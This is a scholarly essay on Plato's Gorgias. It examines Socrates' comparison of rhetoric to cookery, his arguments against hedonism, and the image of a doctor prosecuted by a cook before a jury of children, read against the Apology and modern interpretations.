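Greek orators were still answering Plato five centuries later. *… Largely Fictions …* lists three works that Aelius Aristides wrote against the *Gorgias* in the second century AD. One defends oratory. Another defends Miltiades, Themistocles, Cimon and Pericles, the four statesmen in whom Socrates found no true skill, and the third is addressed to a man called Capito. According to Livius' *Aelius Aristides' Defense of Oratory*, Aristides wrote the defence of oratory after 145 AD, when Cynic philosophers had revived Plato's attack.

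Aristides defends oratory by comparing it with philosophy. Some men use philosophy as an excuse and turn out to be scoundrels, he says, but we should say that they have failed at philosophy rather than dishonour it. In the same way, according to Sententiae Antiquae's *Judging on Aspiration not Failure*, he argues that an orator who flatters or abuses people is bad at oratory.

This is a bolder claim than Gorgias's, because the boxer who hits his father may still be boxing very well, whereas Aristides thinks a flatterer has failed as an orator. It is also a fair reply to Socrates, who compares medicine at its best with rhetoric as he finds it in the Assembly. If we judge medicine by the doctor who knows his business, we should judge oratory by the orator who knows his. But Aristides needs some reason, apart from his high opinion of oratory, to think that benefiting the audience is part of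 the skill. Most people would say that a flatterer who wins every vote is good at oratory but a bad man. Socrates could also accept Aristides's definition, since he allows that there might be a noble kind of rhetoric (503a), and then ask Aristides to name somebody who has practised it.

Bittrich's *Ein Plädoyer für die Redekunst* describes a stranger reply from Aristides, who treats the charge that rhetoric isn't a craft as a compliment. In the *Phaedrus* and the *Ion*, Plato's Socrates connects poetry with divine inspiration, and Aristides tries to claim the same inspiration for oratory. An inspired speaker might well say true and useful things without being able to explain them. But his listeners couldn't ask him for his reasons, and a man who only thought he was inspired might sound exactly the same.

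The historical Gorgias had already come closer to an explanation of how speech works. In the *Encomium of Helen* he argues that Helen was not to blame for going to Troy, whether the cause was the gods, force, speech or love. To explain how speech could overpower someone, he turns to medicine (section 14). Just as different drugs draw different humours, or fluids, out of the body, different speeches cause grief, joy, fear or courage, and others "drug and bewitch the soul", in the translation that the chapter in Shaw's guide uses. Łapiński (2025), in *Dusza, ciało i potęga słowa w Pochwale Heleny Gorgiasza*, argues that Gorgias explains the power of language by treating body and soul as a unity, whereas Socrates begins his scheme by giving them separate crafts (464b).

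The passage only outlines a theory, since Gorgias matches kinds of speech to kinds of effect without saying which words produce which effect, or why. Still, it is a problem for Socrates's comparison of rhetoric to cookery. Drugs belong to medicine rather than cookery, and a drug need not taste nice to work. Similarly, a speech that fills its hearers with fear or grief doesn't obviously work by giving them pleasure.

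However, the comparison with drugs does not wholly favor the orator. Gorgias himself says that some drugs kill. A man who knew what every drug did to the body would be as well equipped to poison people as to heal them. To be a doctor, he would also have to know which of these effects his patient needed, and nothing in the *Encomium* suggests that an orator knows what his audience needs.

### Are pleasure and the good different?

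The charge that rhetoric cannot explain the causes of what it does, like the charge that it aims at pleasure, depends on a difference between pleasure and the good. Socrates says that flatterers lack, above all, knowledge of better and worse (500b). If the good were pleasure, a cook who learnt why people enjoy their food would know what was good for them, and medicine could add only other ways to produce enjoyment.

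Callicles gives Socrates the chance to argue the point by saying that a happy man has all the desires and can satisfy them (494c). Socrates asks whether someone with an itch could live happily by scratching it all his life, and Callicles says yes (494c–d). As the examples become more embarrassing, Callicles insists that the pleasant and the good are the same, explaining that he doesn't want to contradict himself (495a). Socrates then offers two arguments against this view.

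The argument from thirst goes like this:

- Nobody fares well and badly at the same time, or stops doing both at once, just as an eye can't be healthy and diseased together or lose both conditions together (495e–496b).
- So if a person can have two things together and lose them together, those two things are not the good and the bad (496c).
- Thirst is painful, and drinking when thirsty is pleasant, so a thirsty man who drinks feels pleasure and pain together (496c–e).
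- When his thirst stops, so does his pleasure in drinking (497b–c).
- Pleasure and pain are therefore not the good and the bad (497d).

The weak point is the claim that good and bad things exclude each other. This is plausible for how a person is doing overall, but pleasures and pains are only parts of that. A merchant can profit on one cargo and lose money on another in the same afternoon, though he can't end the day both richer and poorer. A hedonist, someone who thinks pleasure is the only good, can say that the drinker has something good and something bad at the same moment, and that whether he is doing well depends on the balance. Socrates blurs this distinction when he speaks of "good things and happiness" together (496b), and Callicles doesn't object.

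Callicles could hardly have used the hedonist's answer anyway. He has said that a pleasant life needs the largest possible inflow (494b), and he grants that all want is painful (496d), so the life he recommends requires a constant supply of pain. Someone who also counted pleasures that don't follow a want, such as an unexpected pleasant smell, would be less vulnerable to this objection.

Socrates's other argument is about cowards. Callicles agrees that good people are good because good things are present in them, just as beautiful people are beautiful because beauty is present in them (497e). He also agrees that good people are the brave and the wise, and that cowards and fools are bad. But fools enjoy themselves about as much as wise men, and when an enemy army withdraws, cowards are at least as pleased as the brave, and perhaps more (498a–c). If pleasures are the good things, then whoever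 is enjoying himself is good, and a coward watching the enemy leave is as good as the brave soldier beside him, or even better (498d–499b).

This depends on an ambiguity. Beauty makes the person who has it beautiful, but money doesn't make its owner a good man, even if money is a good thing. A hedonist can say that pleasure is like money in that it makes a life go well, whether or not the person living it deserves admiration. Callicles can't easily say this, because he admires people for courage and intelligence, not for how much they enjoy themselves. His theory that pleasure is the good conflicts with his low opinion of cowards. He gives up the theory without defending it, accusing Socrates of seizing on concessions made in jest and saying that of course everyone thinks some pleasures better than others (499b).

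Neither argument, then, refutes a careful hedonist, but Socrates can attack flattery without refuting one. He says that flattery offers whatever is most pleasant *for the moment* (464d), and a hedonist can agree that a pleasure now may prevent greater pleasure later. A hedonist can even accept Socrates' claim that the good pleasures of eating and drinking are the ones that produce health (499d), on the ground that sick people enjoy less. Like everyone else, he will go to the doctor because he can't tell from the taste of a meal what it will do to him next week. On his theory too, a cook who cares only about tonight's dinner is a flatterer. Socrates' attack requires only that what people enjoy now can differ from what turns out to be good for them, whether or not the good consists of pleasure.

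### What a theory of persuasion would leave out

Suppose somebody finished the work Aristotle began and could explain why any given speech will move any given audience. Socrates would have to stop calling this person's skill irrational. If the speeches frightened people as often as they soothed them, he would also have trouble calling it flattery. It might well be a craft in the ordinary sense, with principles that can be written down and taught. But someone could master this theory of what makes people believe things without knowing which beliefs are good for people.

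Gorgias's visits to the sick are the clearest example, although he tells the story to advertise rhetoric. Herodicus, the doctor, knew that a patient needed cautery, and Gorgias knew how to get the patient to agree. If Herodicus had been mistaken, Gorgias would have persuaded the patient just as easily, and his skill would not have helped him notice the mistake. He could have studied medicine and judged the case himself, but then he would have been relying on medicine.

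## Why does the doctor lose before a jury of children?

Gorgias persuaded his brother's patients to accept treatment when the brother, a doctor, could not (456b). Socrates twice imagines a doctor who has no orator to help him, and both times the doctor loses. In the speech to Polus, the doctor competes with a cook before children and starves (464d–e). Near the end of the dialogue, the cook prosecutes him before a jury of children, and he can find nothing to say (521e–522b). Socrates presents the trial as a new use of the case he "made out to Polus" (521e), but the children decide a different question each time, and the trial leaves the doctor much worse off.

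### The competition

In the competition, boys, or men as foolish as boys, judge whether the cook or the doctor understands good and bad food (464d). That is the right question, and it differs from asking whose dinner they would rather eat, to which "the cook's" would be a correct answer. When they choose the cook, the doctor, who knows more about food, starves, presumably because nobody pays him.

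Gorgias had already conceded the principle behind this defeat, that an orator is more persuasive than a doctor only among people who know nothing about health (459a). Socrates then extends the point to every craft. An orator never needs to know the truth about a subject. He needs only "some device of persuasion" that makes him seem to know more than the experts when he speaks to people who don't know the subject (459b–c). Jenks (2007), in *The Sounds of Silence*, describes this as "the ignorant persuading the ignorant".

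Ignorance here means not knowing the subject, so even a jury of excellent shipbuilders would be ignorant about medicine. Catana (2019), in *The Ethical Discussion of Protection (Boētheia) in Plato's Gorgias*, notes that Socrates uses *dikastēs*, the ordinary Greek word for a juror, for the children who judge their doctor's cures (522a). The children can't see what benefits their health and notice only what seems sweet. Catana reads this as a parallel with jurors who lack insight and so fall for a speaker's tricks.

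Socrates establishes at 459a–c that if an orator out-persuades an expert, the audience must be ignorant. It doesn't follow that an ignorant audience will always prefer the orator. It might back the expert by luck, or because he has a good name or happens to speak well. Socrates takes the claim that the orator would win from Gorgias's own boast (456b–c) and doesn't test it. Ignorance therefore explains how the doctor can lose, but not why he does. In the competition with the pastry cook, he loses because the cook gives the boys pleasure with his food while making his claim, and the doctor gives them none.

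### What changes at the trial

Socrates leads up to the trial by asking Callicles whether he should struggle with the Athenians like a doctor, to make them as good as possible, or serve their wants and humour them (521a). Callicles recommends serving them. When Socrates calls this a flatterer's work, Callicles tells him to use an uglier name if he likes, and starts to repeat what will happen to Socrates otherwise (521b).

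Socrates admits that he could be taken to court, and says he would be a fool not to realise that in this city anything might happen to anyone (521c). He is sure that his prosecutor would be a villain, since no honest man would prosecute somebody who had done no wrong, and he would not be surprised if the court put him to death (521d). He thinks he is one of the few Athenians, perhaps the only one, who attempts true statesmanship, the craft of making citizens better. Because his speeches aim at what is best and not at what is most pleasant, he will have nothing to say in court (521d–e). He will be like a doctor whom a cook accuses before a jury of children (521e).

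In the competition the boys were choosing an adviser, and perhaps neither man had ever treated them. By the time of the trial the doctor has operated on the jurors, and they remember how much his treatment hurt, which the boys may not have known. An Athenian juror normally judged between two other people, but each of these jurors is an injured party who has to decide whether the man who hurt him was doing him good.

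The cook also has an easier job as prosecutor than he did at 464d, where he had to claim that he knew which foods were healthy and a sceptical boy could have asked how he knew. At the trial he can leave health out and ask the children to recall what each man did to them.

### What the prosecutor leaves out

In Lamb's translation of Plato (521e–522a), the cook's whole speech is one long sentence. He begins with the verdict he wants, telling the children that the doctor has done them all "a great deal of personal mischief", and only then gives his evidence.

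The cook says that the doctor "destroys even the youngest of you by cutting and burning". Doctors really did cut and burn, in surgery and cautery. Mentioning the youngest makes the jurors feel protective as well as aggrieved. The cook adds that the doctor "starves and chokes" them. The starving is a diet. The choking is harder to identify, though a child who had to swallow something foul might well describe it that way. The "nasty bitter draughts" are drugs, and the enforced hunger and thirst are diet again. Together these complaints cover surgery, drugs and regimen, the three branches of Greek medicine, so the cook is accusing the doctor of ordinary medical practice.

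The cook ends by saying that he was "not like" the doctor, because he used to stuff the children with nice things of every sort (522a). This is also true, but he doesn't say that the nice things were good for them.

Every event in the cook's speech took place. Only the words "mischief" and "destroys" are false, and a listener who didn't know what the treatments were for could not tell, since cutting and burning people usually harms them. So the cook can mislead the jury without inventing any events. He may not even be lying, because a man who knows nothing about medicine could sincerely think the doctor was a menace.

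The doctor replies with the fact that the cook omitted: "All this I did, my boys, for your health" (522a). Socrates expects a loud outcry from the jury, and Callicles supposes there would be one. The doctor would then have no idea what to say (522b).

Socrates doesn't explain why the children shout, but the doctor's answer is a poor one from their point of view. He admits everything in the charge and adds only that he did it for their health. The children can't see his purpose, and a poisoner would make the same claim. Even a child who believed him completely would know only that he meant well, not whether the treatment worked, since a well-meaning quack also acts for his patients' health.

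Jenks draws a comparison with the philosopher's return to the cave in Plato's *Republic*. If the philosopher told the prisoners plainly what he thought of their condition, they might become angry enough to kill him (517a), so, as Jenks reads it, he tells them stories instead. Plain speech would anger the prisoners because it would insult them. The doctor's answer may also insult the children, since it implies that he knows better than they do what is good for them, but their main grievance is that he hurt them, which he admits.

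### The children's reasoning in numbers

The children may be reasoning quite well with the ideas they have. Here is an invented example, not Plato's. Suppose a child sorts adults into enemies, who hurt him 90% of the time, and friends, who hurt him 10% of the time. He has no idea which kind a certain man is, so he starts at even odds. Then the man burns him with a hot iron. Out of 100 such men, 50 would be enemies, and 45 of them would hurt him. The other 50 would be friends, and 5 of them would hurt him. Since 45 of the 50 men who hurt him are enemies, the child concludes there is a 90% chance that this man is an enemy. A second burn raises the chance to nearly 99%.

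Suppose the child still has the idea of an enemy, but in place of "friend" he has "doctor", someone who hurts him 90% of the time in order to make him well. A doctor is now as likely to burn him as an enemy is, so the burn gives him no reason to favor either idea, and he stays at 50% even after twenty more burns. He no longer counts the pain against the man, though he doesn't trust him yet.

Then the patient recovers. If recovery is 80% likely under a doctor and 20% likely under an enemy, 40 out of 50 doctors would have a patient who recovered, and so would 10 out of 50 enemies. Enemies account for 10 of those 50 recoveries, so the chance that the man is an enemy falls to 20%.

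Both children do the same arithmetic correctly, and the one who convicts the doctor goes wrong only because it has never occurred to him that somebody might hurt him for his own good. The cook relies on this in his speech. He doesn't argue that the doctor had no good purpose, because that would make the children consider whether he had one.

The doctor's one-line reply does mention that he hurts the children to heal them, but a child can understand this idea and still find it implausible. Suppose the child has heard of doctors but thinks that enemies are nine times as common. After the burn he is still 90% sure that the man is an enemy, because the burn fits both ideas equally well. One recovery lowers this to about 69%. After a second it is 36%, and he thinks the man is probably a doctor.

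A child can misjudge the cook in a similar way. If he believes that only friends give treats, he will think anyone who gives him treats is a friend. To doubt the cook, he needs the idea of a flatterer, someone who gives as many treats as a friend does but doesn't care what happens to the child afterwards.

The example makes the child's judgment easier than it often is, because he can see clearly who was treating him when he got better or worse. Socrates thinks that people often get this wrong. Those whom cooks like Mithaikos have fattened fall ill some time later, and in their ignorance they blame whoever is advising them at the time and go on praising the cooks (518c–d). On this account, the doctor arrives just as the cook's dinners take effect. A child who recorded which adult was present whenever he felt ill would therefore have what seemed to him good evidence that doctors make people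 ill.

### Socrates in the doctor's place

Socrates applies the image to himself at 522b, in wording close enough to the cook's charge to work as a pun. He expects that someone may say he corrupts younger men by reducing them to perplexity, or abuses older men with bitter words in public and private. Each complaint repeats a Greek word from the cook's speech.

| The cook on the doctor (521e–522a) | The charge Socrates expects (522b) | Greek word in both |
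|---|---|---|
| "destroys even the youngest of you" | "corrupt the younger men" | *diaphtheirein*, to ruin or corrupt |
| chokes the children "to distraction" | "reducing them to perplexity" | *aporein*, to be at a loss |
| "nasty bitter draughts" | "bitter expressions" | *pikros*, bitter |

Socrates's questions usually produce perplexity. People who thought they knew what courage or justice was find that they can't say. He regards this as treatment, and earlier tells Polus to submit to the argument as he would to a doctor (475d). The related Greek noun *aporia* describes the doctor himself when he is "at a loss" in front of the jury (522b).

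Plato's first readers would have recognised the charge of corrupting the young from Socrates' trial in 399 BC. Plato's *Apology* presents itself as Socrates' speech at that trial, but Ober says nobody can determine how closely it follows what he really said, so comparing it with the *Gorgias* means comparing two of Plato's accounts. Catana also reports Doyle's argument that the *Gorgias* brings the trial to mind from its opening lines. Socrates is late because his friend Chaerephon kept him in the marketplace (447a), and in the *Apology* Chaerephon asks the oracle at Delphi whether anyone is wiser than Socrates (21a). The oracle's reply led Socrates to start questioning people.

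The sworn charge in Plato's *Apology* has another part, that Socrates does not believe in the gods of the state (24b–c). The cook's speech contains nothing like it, so the image covers only half of the indictment, though it covers that half in detail. Rich young men enjoyed watching Socrates examine people and began to do it themselves. The people they examined were angry with Socrates instead of themselves, and said that he corrupted the young (23c–d). The sick diners at 518d make the same mistake when they blame the man who is advising them. When somebody asked the people who had been examined what Socrates taught, they had no answer and repeated the stock complaints against philosophers "that they may not seem to be at a loss" (23d).

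The prosecutors fit the cook's part fairly well too. Socrates says that Meletus was angry on behalf of the poets, Anytus on behalf of the craftsmen and politicians, and Lycon on behalf of the orators (23e–24a). In the *Gorgias*, both tragic poets and orators count as flatterers of a crowd (502b–e). Catana adds that Meletus would fit the description of the villain whom Socrates expects to prosecute him.

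The *Apology* also has something like a jury of children. Socrates says he fears his old accusers more than the new ones because they "got hold of most of you in childhood", when the jurors were readiest to believe what they heard, and because nobody was there to speak for the defence (18b–c). The jurors are adults now, but many of them formed their opinion of him as boys. This explanation is milder than the one in the *Gorgias*, because it leaves open whether jurors who heard one side of a case when they were too young to judge it could judge it properly now.

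Socrates also thinks he would have convinced his jurors if Athens, like some other places, had a law that capital cases must last several days, but he can't remove great prejudices in a short time (Plato, *Apology* 37a–b). He gives Gorgias the same reason why an orator can't teach a court (455a). The children's outcry at 522a, by contrast, suggests that more time would not have helped the doctor.

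### Did Socrates have nothing to say?

In the *Gorgias*, Socrates predicts that he won't have a word to say in court (521e) and won't be able to tell the jury that he speaks justly and in their interest (522b–c). In the *Apology* he says almost exactly that, and at length. He tells the jurors that he has neglected his own affairs for years, but "I am always busy in your interest" (Plato, 31b). After they find him guilty, and before they sentence him, he proposes that the city reward him with free meals in its public dining hall, an honour it gave to Olympic victors. He says a victor "makes you seem to be happy, whereas I make you happy in reality" (Plato, 36d–e). This is the distinction between flattery and medicine.

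So "nothing to say" can't mean silence if the two works are to agree. It is better read as meaning that Socrates would have nothing to say that would work. In the *Apology*, he denies that he lost for want of words and says he lost because he was unwilling to say "such things as you would have liked best to hear" (38d). Ober's version has "the things that you would find it most pleasant" to hear and gives the Greek, *hêdista*. This is the superlative of the word for "pleasant" that Socrates uses in the *Gorgias* when he says that flattery offers whatever is most pleasant (464d).

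Ober's account of what jurors expected explains why Socrates had so little else to offer. They expected a defendant to show that he had benefited the city, usually by listing what he had spent on it from his own property. Socrates says at 522b that he will be unable to point to any pleasures he has provided, which the jurors regard as services and benefits. In the *Apology*, as Ober puts it, he claims a reward for "inflicting therapeutic pain", as if the doctor were asking the children to reward him for surgery.

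Socrates also makes the doctor's situation worse for himself by attacking the jurors. Under questioning, Meletus says that every Athenian improves the young except Socrates, who corrupts them. Socrates asks whether the same is true of horses, which a few trainers improve and most people harm (Plato, 25a–b). Ober points out that most jurors would have agreed with Meletus, so the comparison refutes them too. To acquit, a juror had to accept that he and his fellow citizens were the ones harming the young.

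Ober thinks Socrates' speech in the *Apology* shows that he hoped to teach some of the jurors, since he would have had no reason to make it if he thought his fellow citizens incapable of learning. This seems right, and it makes it hard to read the jury of children in the *Gorgias* as Plato's settled view of Athenian juries.

The vote at Socrates' trial was closer than the doctor's trial suggests. Maratea, in a university thesis, compares the *Gorgias* with the *Apology* and takes Socrates to be predicting that he would lose by a landslide. The *Gorgias* gives no numbers, but it has every child on the jury shouting, which suggests a lopsided vote. The real jury convicted Socrates by 280 to 220, and he says he would have gone free if thirty jurors had changed sides (*Apology* 36a). So 44% of the jury voted for him, after he had told them that they were corrupting their own sons.

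In the *Apology*, Socrates says that the verdict didn't surprise him but the closeness of the vote did, because he had expected to lose by a large majority (36a). The *Apology* and the *Gorgias* agree about what he expected, but the *Apology* shows that he was too pessimistic about the margin. After the sentence, he speaks separately to the jurors who voted to acquit him and says they are the ones he can properly call judges (40a). Plato knew the count when he wrote the *Gorgias*, but he still gave the doctor a jury with no one on his side.

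### Is the defendant really a doctor?

In the image, Socrates tells Callicles that the man on trial is a doctor. The jurors who tried Socrates in 399 BC had no one to tell them that he was one, and some readers doubt that he was. Arieti, in *The Gorgias*, reads the dialogue as a play in which Socrates improves no citizen. Callicles begins as a charming host and ends sullen and angry, which Arieti blames on Socrates's rudeness. Socrates also twice mentions Alcibiades (481d, 519a), a politician he loved who became one of the most notorious men of the war with Sparta. Arieti thinks Plato wants readers to remember Socrates's failure with him. On this reading, the comparison with a jury of children shows contempt for Athens, and Plato expects his audience to reject both Callicles's way of life and the extreme to which Socrates takes philosophy.

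If Arieti is right, some of the jurors who convicted Socrates weren't making the child's mistake. They may have understood that a man can hurt people for their own good, and looked for a patient whom Socrates had cured. In the invented example, a child who knows what a doctor is but doesn't recover should raise his estimate of the chance that he is dealing with an enemy from 50% to 80%.

Callicles is weak evidence against Socrates, because he keeps trying to leave the discussion, and a doctor isn't to blame for patients who won't take the medicine. Socrates himself complains that Callicles can't bear to be improved (505c). Callicles does admit that Socrates seems to be right, though he isn't quite convinced (513c). Alcibiades is a harder case. Socrates judges Pericles and the other famous statesmen by whether the citizens became better under their care (515d–516d), so he can hardly object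 to being judged by whether friends like Alcibiades became better. At 521d he claims only to attempt true statesmanship. The comparison with a doctor hides how modest this claim is, since a doctor is supposed to have mastered his craft.

### Why Socrates would die easily

Callicles then asks whether it is a fine thing for a man in a city to be unable to defend himself (522c). Socrates says that it is, as long as the man has protected himself in another way, by never saying or doing anything unjust to men or gods (522c–d).

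Catana argues that this answer completes a change in the meaning of *boētheia*, "help" or "protection", a common word in Athenian court speeches. When Callicles warned Socrates about a trial, he meant the power to save oneself in court (486b) and, Catana stresses, to protect one's family and friends. Socrates redefines both protection and shame. The protection worth having keeps a person from doing wrong (509b–c), and Socrates would be ashamed if anyone showed that he lacked it, whether in front of many people, a few or just one. He would be upset if he died for lack of it, but if he died for "lack of flattering rhetoric", Callicles would see him take his death easily (522d–e).

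This depends on Socrates' earlier conclusion that doing injustice is worse than suffering it (475e). A jury that condemns an innocent man does him an injustice, so the jurors are worse off than he is. In the *Apology* he says that wickedness runs faster than death, and that wickedness has caught his accusers, while he, being old and slow, has been caught only by death (39a–b).

Socrates' argument needs another step, which the *Gorgias* doesn't spell out. Losing a trial may be better than doing wrong, but a defendant could try to avoid both by flattering the jury, as the doctor could by giving the children sweets. Socrates must think that this would itself be wrong and not merely undignified. In the *Apology*, he argues that jurors have sworn to judge by the laws and not to hand out favours, so a defendant who gets off by begging has led them to break their oath (35c–d).

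Socrates specifies that he lacks *flattering* rhetoric because he has allowed that there is another kind. He says that the old statesmen used neither the flattering form nor "the genuine art of rhetoric", since the Athenians would not have thrown them out if they had used the latter (517a). This is awkward for him, because if genuine rhetoric keeps its user from being thrown out, then a man who expects the city to execute him hasn't mastered that either. Socrates doesn't draw this conclusion at 522d, and the passage leaves open whether a doctor who spoke better could have won the children over.

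Socrates also claims that nobody fears the mere act of dying unless he is "utterly irrational and unmanly", and that we should instead fear arriving in the next world with a soul full of misdeeds (522e). Plenty of sensible people are afraid to die, and he gives no argument here that they shouldn't be. He is more careful in the *Apology*, where he says death is either like a dreamless sleep or a journey to a place where he can question Homer and Odysseus, and thinks he gains either way (40c–41c).

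In the *Gorgias*, Socrates tells Callicles a story in which the gods used to judge people while they were still alive and fully dressed, and wealth and good looks misled the judges. Zeus therefore had souls judged naked, after death (523b–e). The cook would not have misled these judges. Catana notes that Socrates imagines Callicles speechless before them, as Callicles had imagined Socrates in an Athenian court (486b, 527a).

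Callicles has no reason to find this consoling, since he accepted the premise about injustice only to get the discussion over with. Socrates is calm about his own fate. The doctor may have nothing to fear from the verdict, but the children who convict him lose their treatment. Socrates doesn't say in the *Gorgias* what becomes of them afterwards, but in the *Apology* he warns the Athenians that if they kill him, they are not likely to find another like him and may sleep through the rest of their lives (31a).

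## Could the doctor persuade the children, and should he?

Gorgias's success with his brother's patients (456b) suggests that the doctor could win by having someone else speak for him. The patients had refused medicine, surgery and cautery, much the same treatments that the cook complains of in court (521e–522a). If Gorgias is telling the truth, they agreed once he, rather than a doctor, tried to persuade them.

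Socrates attacks Gorgias's boast that an orator could beat a doctor to a medical post (456b–c), but never the story before it, about persuading patients. Dow explains that at the bedside the doctor chooses the treatment and health is its purpose, so Gorgias decides neither what to urge nor why. By contrast, an orator in public life urges whatever he himself thinks best. Gorgias also talks to one patient at a time, not to a crowd, and Dow is cautious about whether Socrates's attack on rhetoric covers these visits.

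The patient is also easier to persuade than the children. He is ill, presumably wants to get well, and has not yet been cut or burned, so Gorgias only has to convince him that the treatment he fears will bring the health he wants. The children have already been cut and burned, and the doctor is asking them to acquit him. If the doctor hired Gorgias for the trial, Gorgias would be doing an orator's ordinary work, and could win whether or not the treatment had done any good.

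### Why people resist a good argument

If the doctor loses only because his audience knows nothing about health (459a), the remedy is to teach them. Some scholars think Socrates believes something close to this. *Socratic Rhetoric in the Gorgias* (Carone 2005) quotes two of them, Cooper and Penner, and disagrees. Cooper thinks Socrates assumes that instruction in how to behave could be enough to make someone good, and Penner writes that for Socrates "only philosophical dialogue can improve one's fellow citizens". On their view, the children shout at the doctor because nobody has taught them what medicine is for.

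Moss thinks the audience also has a motive for not listening. In her dissertation, *Pleasure, Persuasion and the Good in Plato's "Gorgias"* (2004), she argues that Socrates's method benefits people but is unpleasant, because they want to hear that their values and way of life are right, and he keeps frustrating that desire. Rhetoric persuades them by gratifying the same desire. Since most people confuse what pleases them with what benefits them, they resist Socrates and believe the orator.

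According to *Believing for Practical Reasons in Plato's Gorgias* (Blackson 2023), her later article explains how pleasure turns into belief. The orator guesses what his listeners value, then praises and blames accordingly. They enjoy having their judgments confirmed, conclude that he has done them good, and come to trust him much as young children trust their parents.

Blackson thinks this gets the order wrong. If flattery made an orator look like an expert, his listeners would take his word for things and he wouldn't need arguments, but the historical Gorgias thought arguments mattered a great deal. A patient persuaded by Gorgias but not by the doctor might naturally conclude *afterwards* that Gorgias knew more. Blackson instead attributes the persuasion to wishful thinking. People keep listening to a speaker because they enjoy it, and when he gives them an argument for something they would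 like to be true, they accept it without looking for the flaw.

He gives the example of a parent whose teenage son is out on a cold night watching a meteor shower. Somebody points out that the boy is responsible, and that responsible people dress for the weather. The parent can accept this and stop worrying if he doesn't bother to remember that teenagers dress for how they look.

Blackson's objection isn't decisive, because people may want to hear reasons even from someone they already trust. Moss's account seems to fit the cook better, since he gives the children treats and they believe him about health. Blackson's seems to fit Gorgias's patients better, since nobody enjoys cautery, but a frightened man very much wants to believe that a short, terrible pain will cure him.

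### Callicles as a test

Callicles is the best case for deciding whether resistance comes from ignorance or desire, because he has heard so much of the argument. Early on he says he would happily listen to Socrates question Gorgias all day (458d), but he enjoys it much less when Socrates questions him. Moss's account predicts this, because Socrates was attacking somebody else's values in the earlier conversation.

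At 513c, Callicles half admits that Socrates is right but still isn't persuaded. Socrates attributes this to Callicles' love of the people, not to a lack of information. In Blackson's translation, he says that this love, "existing in your soul, stands against me", but that Callicles will be persuaded if they examine the same questions often and in a better way (513c–d).

Interpreters disagree about what this love is. Blackson reports Woolf's view that Callicles believes whatever those he loves believe, even if he has to contradict himself. This fits Socrates's complaint that Callicles changes his position whenever the Assembly disagrees with him (481d–e). Blackson thinks Callicles only says what pleases the people, to get what he wants from them, and that he loves the power this gives him. He finds it gratifying to believe that such a life is good, so he has a reason not to examine the belief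 closely. Blackson's reading seems better, since a man who thinks the many invented conventional morality to restrain the strong (483b–c) is unlikely to share all their opinions.

On either reading, desire is part of the obstacle, which supports Moss. But the test is imperfect, because Socrates's arguments against hedonism were weak. A listener who suspected a mistake and couldn't find it would also say that Socrates seemed right but hadn't convinced him. Socrates allows for this when he says that they need to examine the questions better as well as more often. Carone takes this remark to be consistent with Socrates's admission that he lacks knowledge.

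Blackson thinks repetition would work because the pain of refutation would eventually outweigh the pleasure of wishful thinking. If so, Callicles would drop a false belief because holding it had become uncomfortable. That might clear the way for learning, but it is not learning, since a stubborn questioner could make someone give up a true belief in the same way.

Moss's dissertation finds the end of the dialogue pessimistic, because desires for pleasure can't be used to lead people to virtue. She sees more hope in shame, because shameful things appear bad and admirable things appear good, and these appearances can overcome the false one that pleasure creates. Socrates does get results this way. Callicles protests that Socrates should be ashamed of his examples (494e), and soon stops claiming that all pleasures are good (499b). Gorgias and Polus also made the concessions that defeated them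 out of shame, if their friends are right (461b–c, 482c–e), but none of the three gave up his way of life. The doctor would have even less success with shame, because the children see nothing shameful in liking sweets.

### Did Socrates want better public speakers?

The doctor can neither flatter the jury nor win with one plain sentence, but Socrates seems to describe another way of speaking when he mentions noble rhetoric (503a), the good orator who has a craft (504d) and true rhetoric (517a). He also claims to attempt true statesmanship (521d). Scholars disagree about whether any of this refers to public speaking.

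Dow argues that Socrates rejects speeches to gatherings like the Assembly and the courts, whatever the speaker's motives, and uses grand names like "true statesmanship" for his own small conversations. The best evidence for this is the passage about the trial, where Socrates says that he attempts true statesmanship and that, *because* he aims at what is best, he will have nothing to say in court (521d–e). If true statesmanship were a better kind of public speaking, it would be strange for a man who practised it to be speechless there. The doctor's patients also end up perplexed (522a), like the people Socrates questions.

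Dow's reading also fits the choice Socrates offers Callicles between a life of philosophy and a life in which he would "make speeches among the people" (500c). Socrates limits the politics he rejects to the kind Callicles and his friends practise "these days", but he doesn't limit the speeches in this way. In the *Apology* he says that his divine sign kept him out of public life (31c–d), and that no one who honestly opposed any multitude would survive (31e). Dow even thinks that when Socrates says he would die for lack of "flattering rhetoric" (522d), "flattering" describes all rhetoric rather than one kind.

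One objection to Dow is that Socrates argues from the record of Athens's actual orators, which, as Dow admits, doesn't prove that nobody could do better. Dow replies that Socrates draws the general conclusion anyway, so a reader who still hopes for a good orator is disagreeing with Socrates, not interpreting him. But Socrates also says that the good orator will have justice in view in any gift he makes and anything he confiscates (504d), which sounds like a description of a man in public office. Dow suggests that Socrates' gift to people is a desire for virtue, and that what he confiscates is their false belief that they know things. This is possible, but it is a strained reading of a remark about confiscation.

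Irwin's 1979 commentary gives a more political reading, though it doesn't quite defend oratory. Carone quotes his view that a person becomes a "true rhetor" only by abandoning rhetorical techniques. According to Dow, Irwin nevertheless takes 504d–e to outline a political arrangement that Plato describes more fully in the *Republic*. The ruler in this arrangement would hold a public position, as Pericles did, but would use it to make people good.

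The best support for this reading is 517b–c, where Socrates says that a good citizen's only task is to redirect the city's appetites, "using persuasion or constraint", to make the citizens better. Socrates can hardly constrain anyone in the marketplace, so he seems to have someone with authority in mind. He also praises Aristides the Just, a real Athenian statesman, as one of the few powerful men who turned out good (526a–b).

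However, if true statesmanship requires authority, it is hard to see how Socrates could be almost the only Athenian attempting it, since he says he is no politician (473e). Aristides, his one model of a just politician, also fails Socrates's own test for a true orator. Socrates says a city doesn't throw out a man who uses true rhetoric (517a), but Athens had ostracised Aristides, voting to banish him for ten years.

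Ancient readers disagreed as well. Dow points out that Cicero, the Roman orator and statesman, listed Socrates among the opponents of oratory. Quintilian, who taught rhetoric in Rome a century later, thought that Socrates was attacking only the rhetoric of his own day and that he recognised an honourable kind. In one of Cicero's dialogues, the orator Crassus says that Plato seemed to him a supreme orator when making fun of orators.

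### Speeches that teach

Crassus has a point, because Socrates makes several long speeches in a dialogue where he asks other people to keep theirs short. Irani (2024), in *The Purpose of Rhetorical Form in Plato*, argues that this isn't hypocrisy, because Plato cares whether a speech helps somebody understand, whatever its length. When Socrates distinguishes persuasion that produces conviction from persuasion that teaches (453d–455a), he doesn't say that only questions and answers can teach.

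The best evidence for this is Socrates's apology to Polus for the long speech about cookery and medicine. He says he deserves to be forgiven, because when he spoke briefly Polus didn't understand him and needed a fuller account (465e). He then offers him the same freedom to speak at length if Polus's answers need it (466a).

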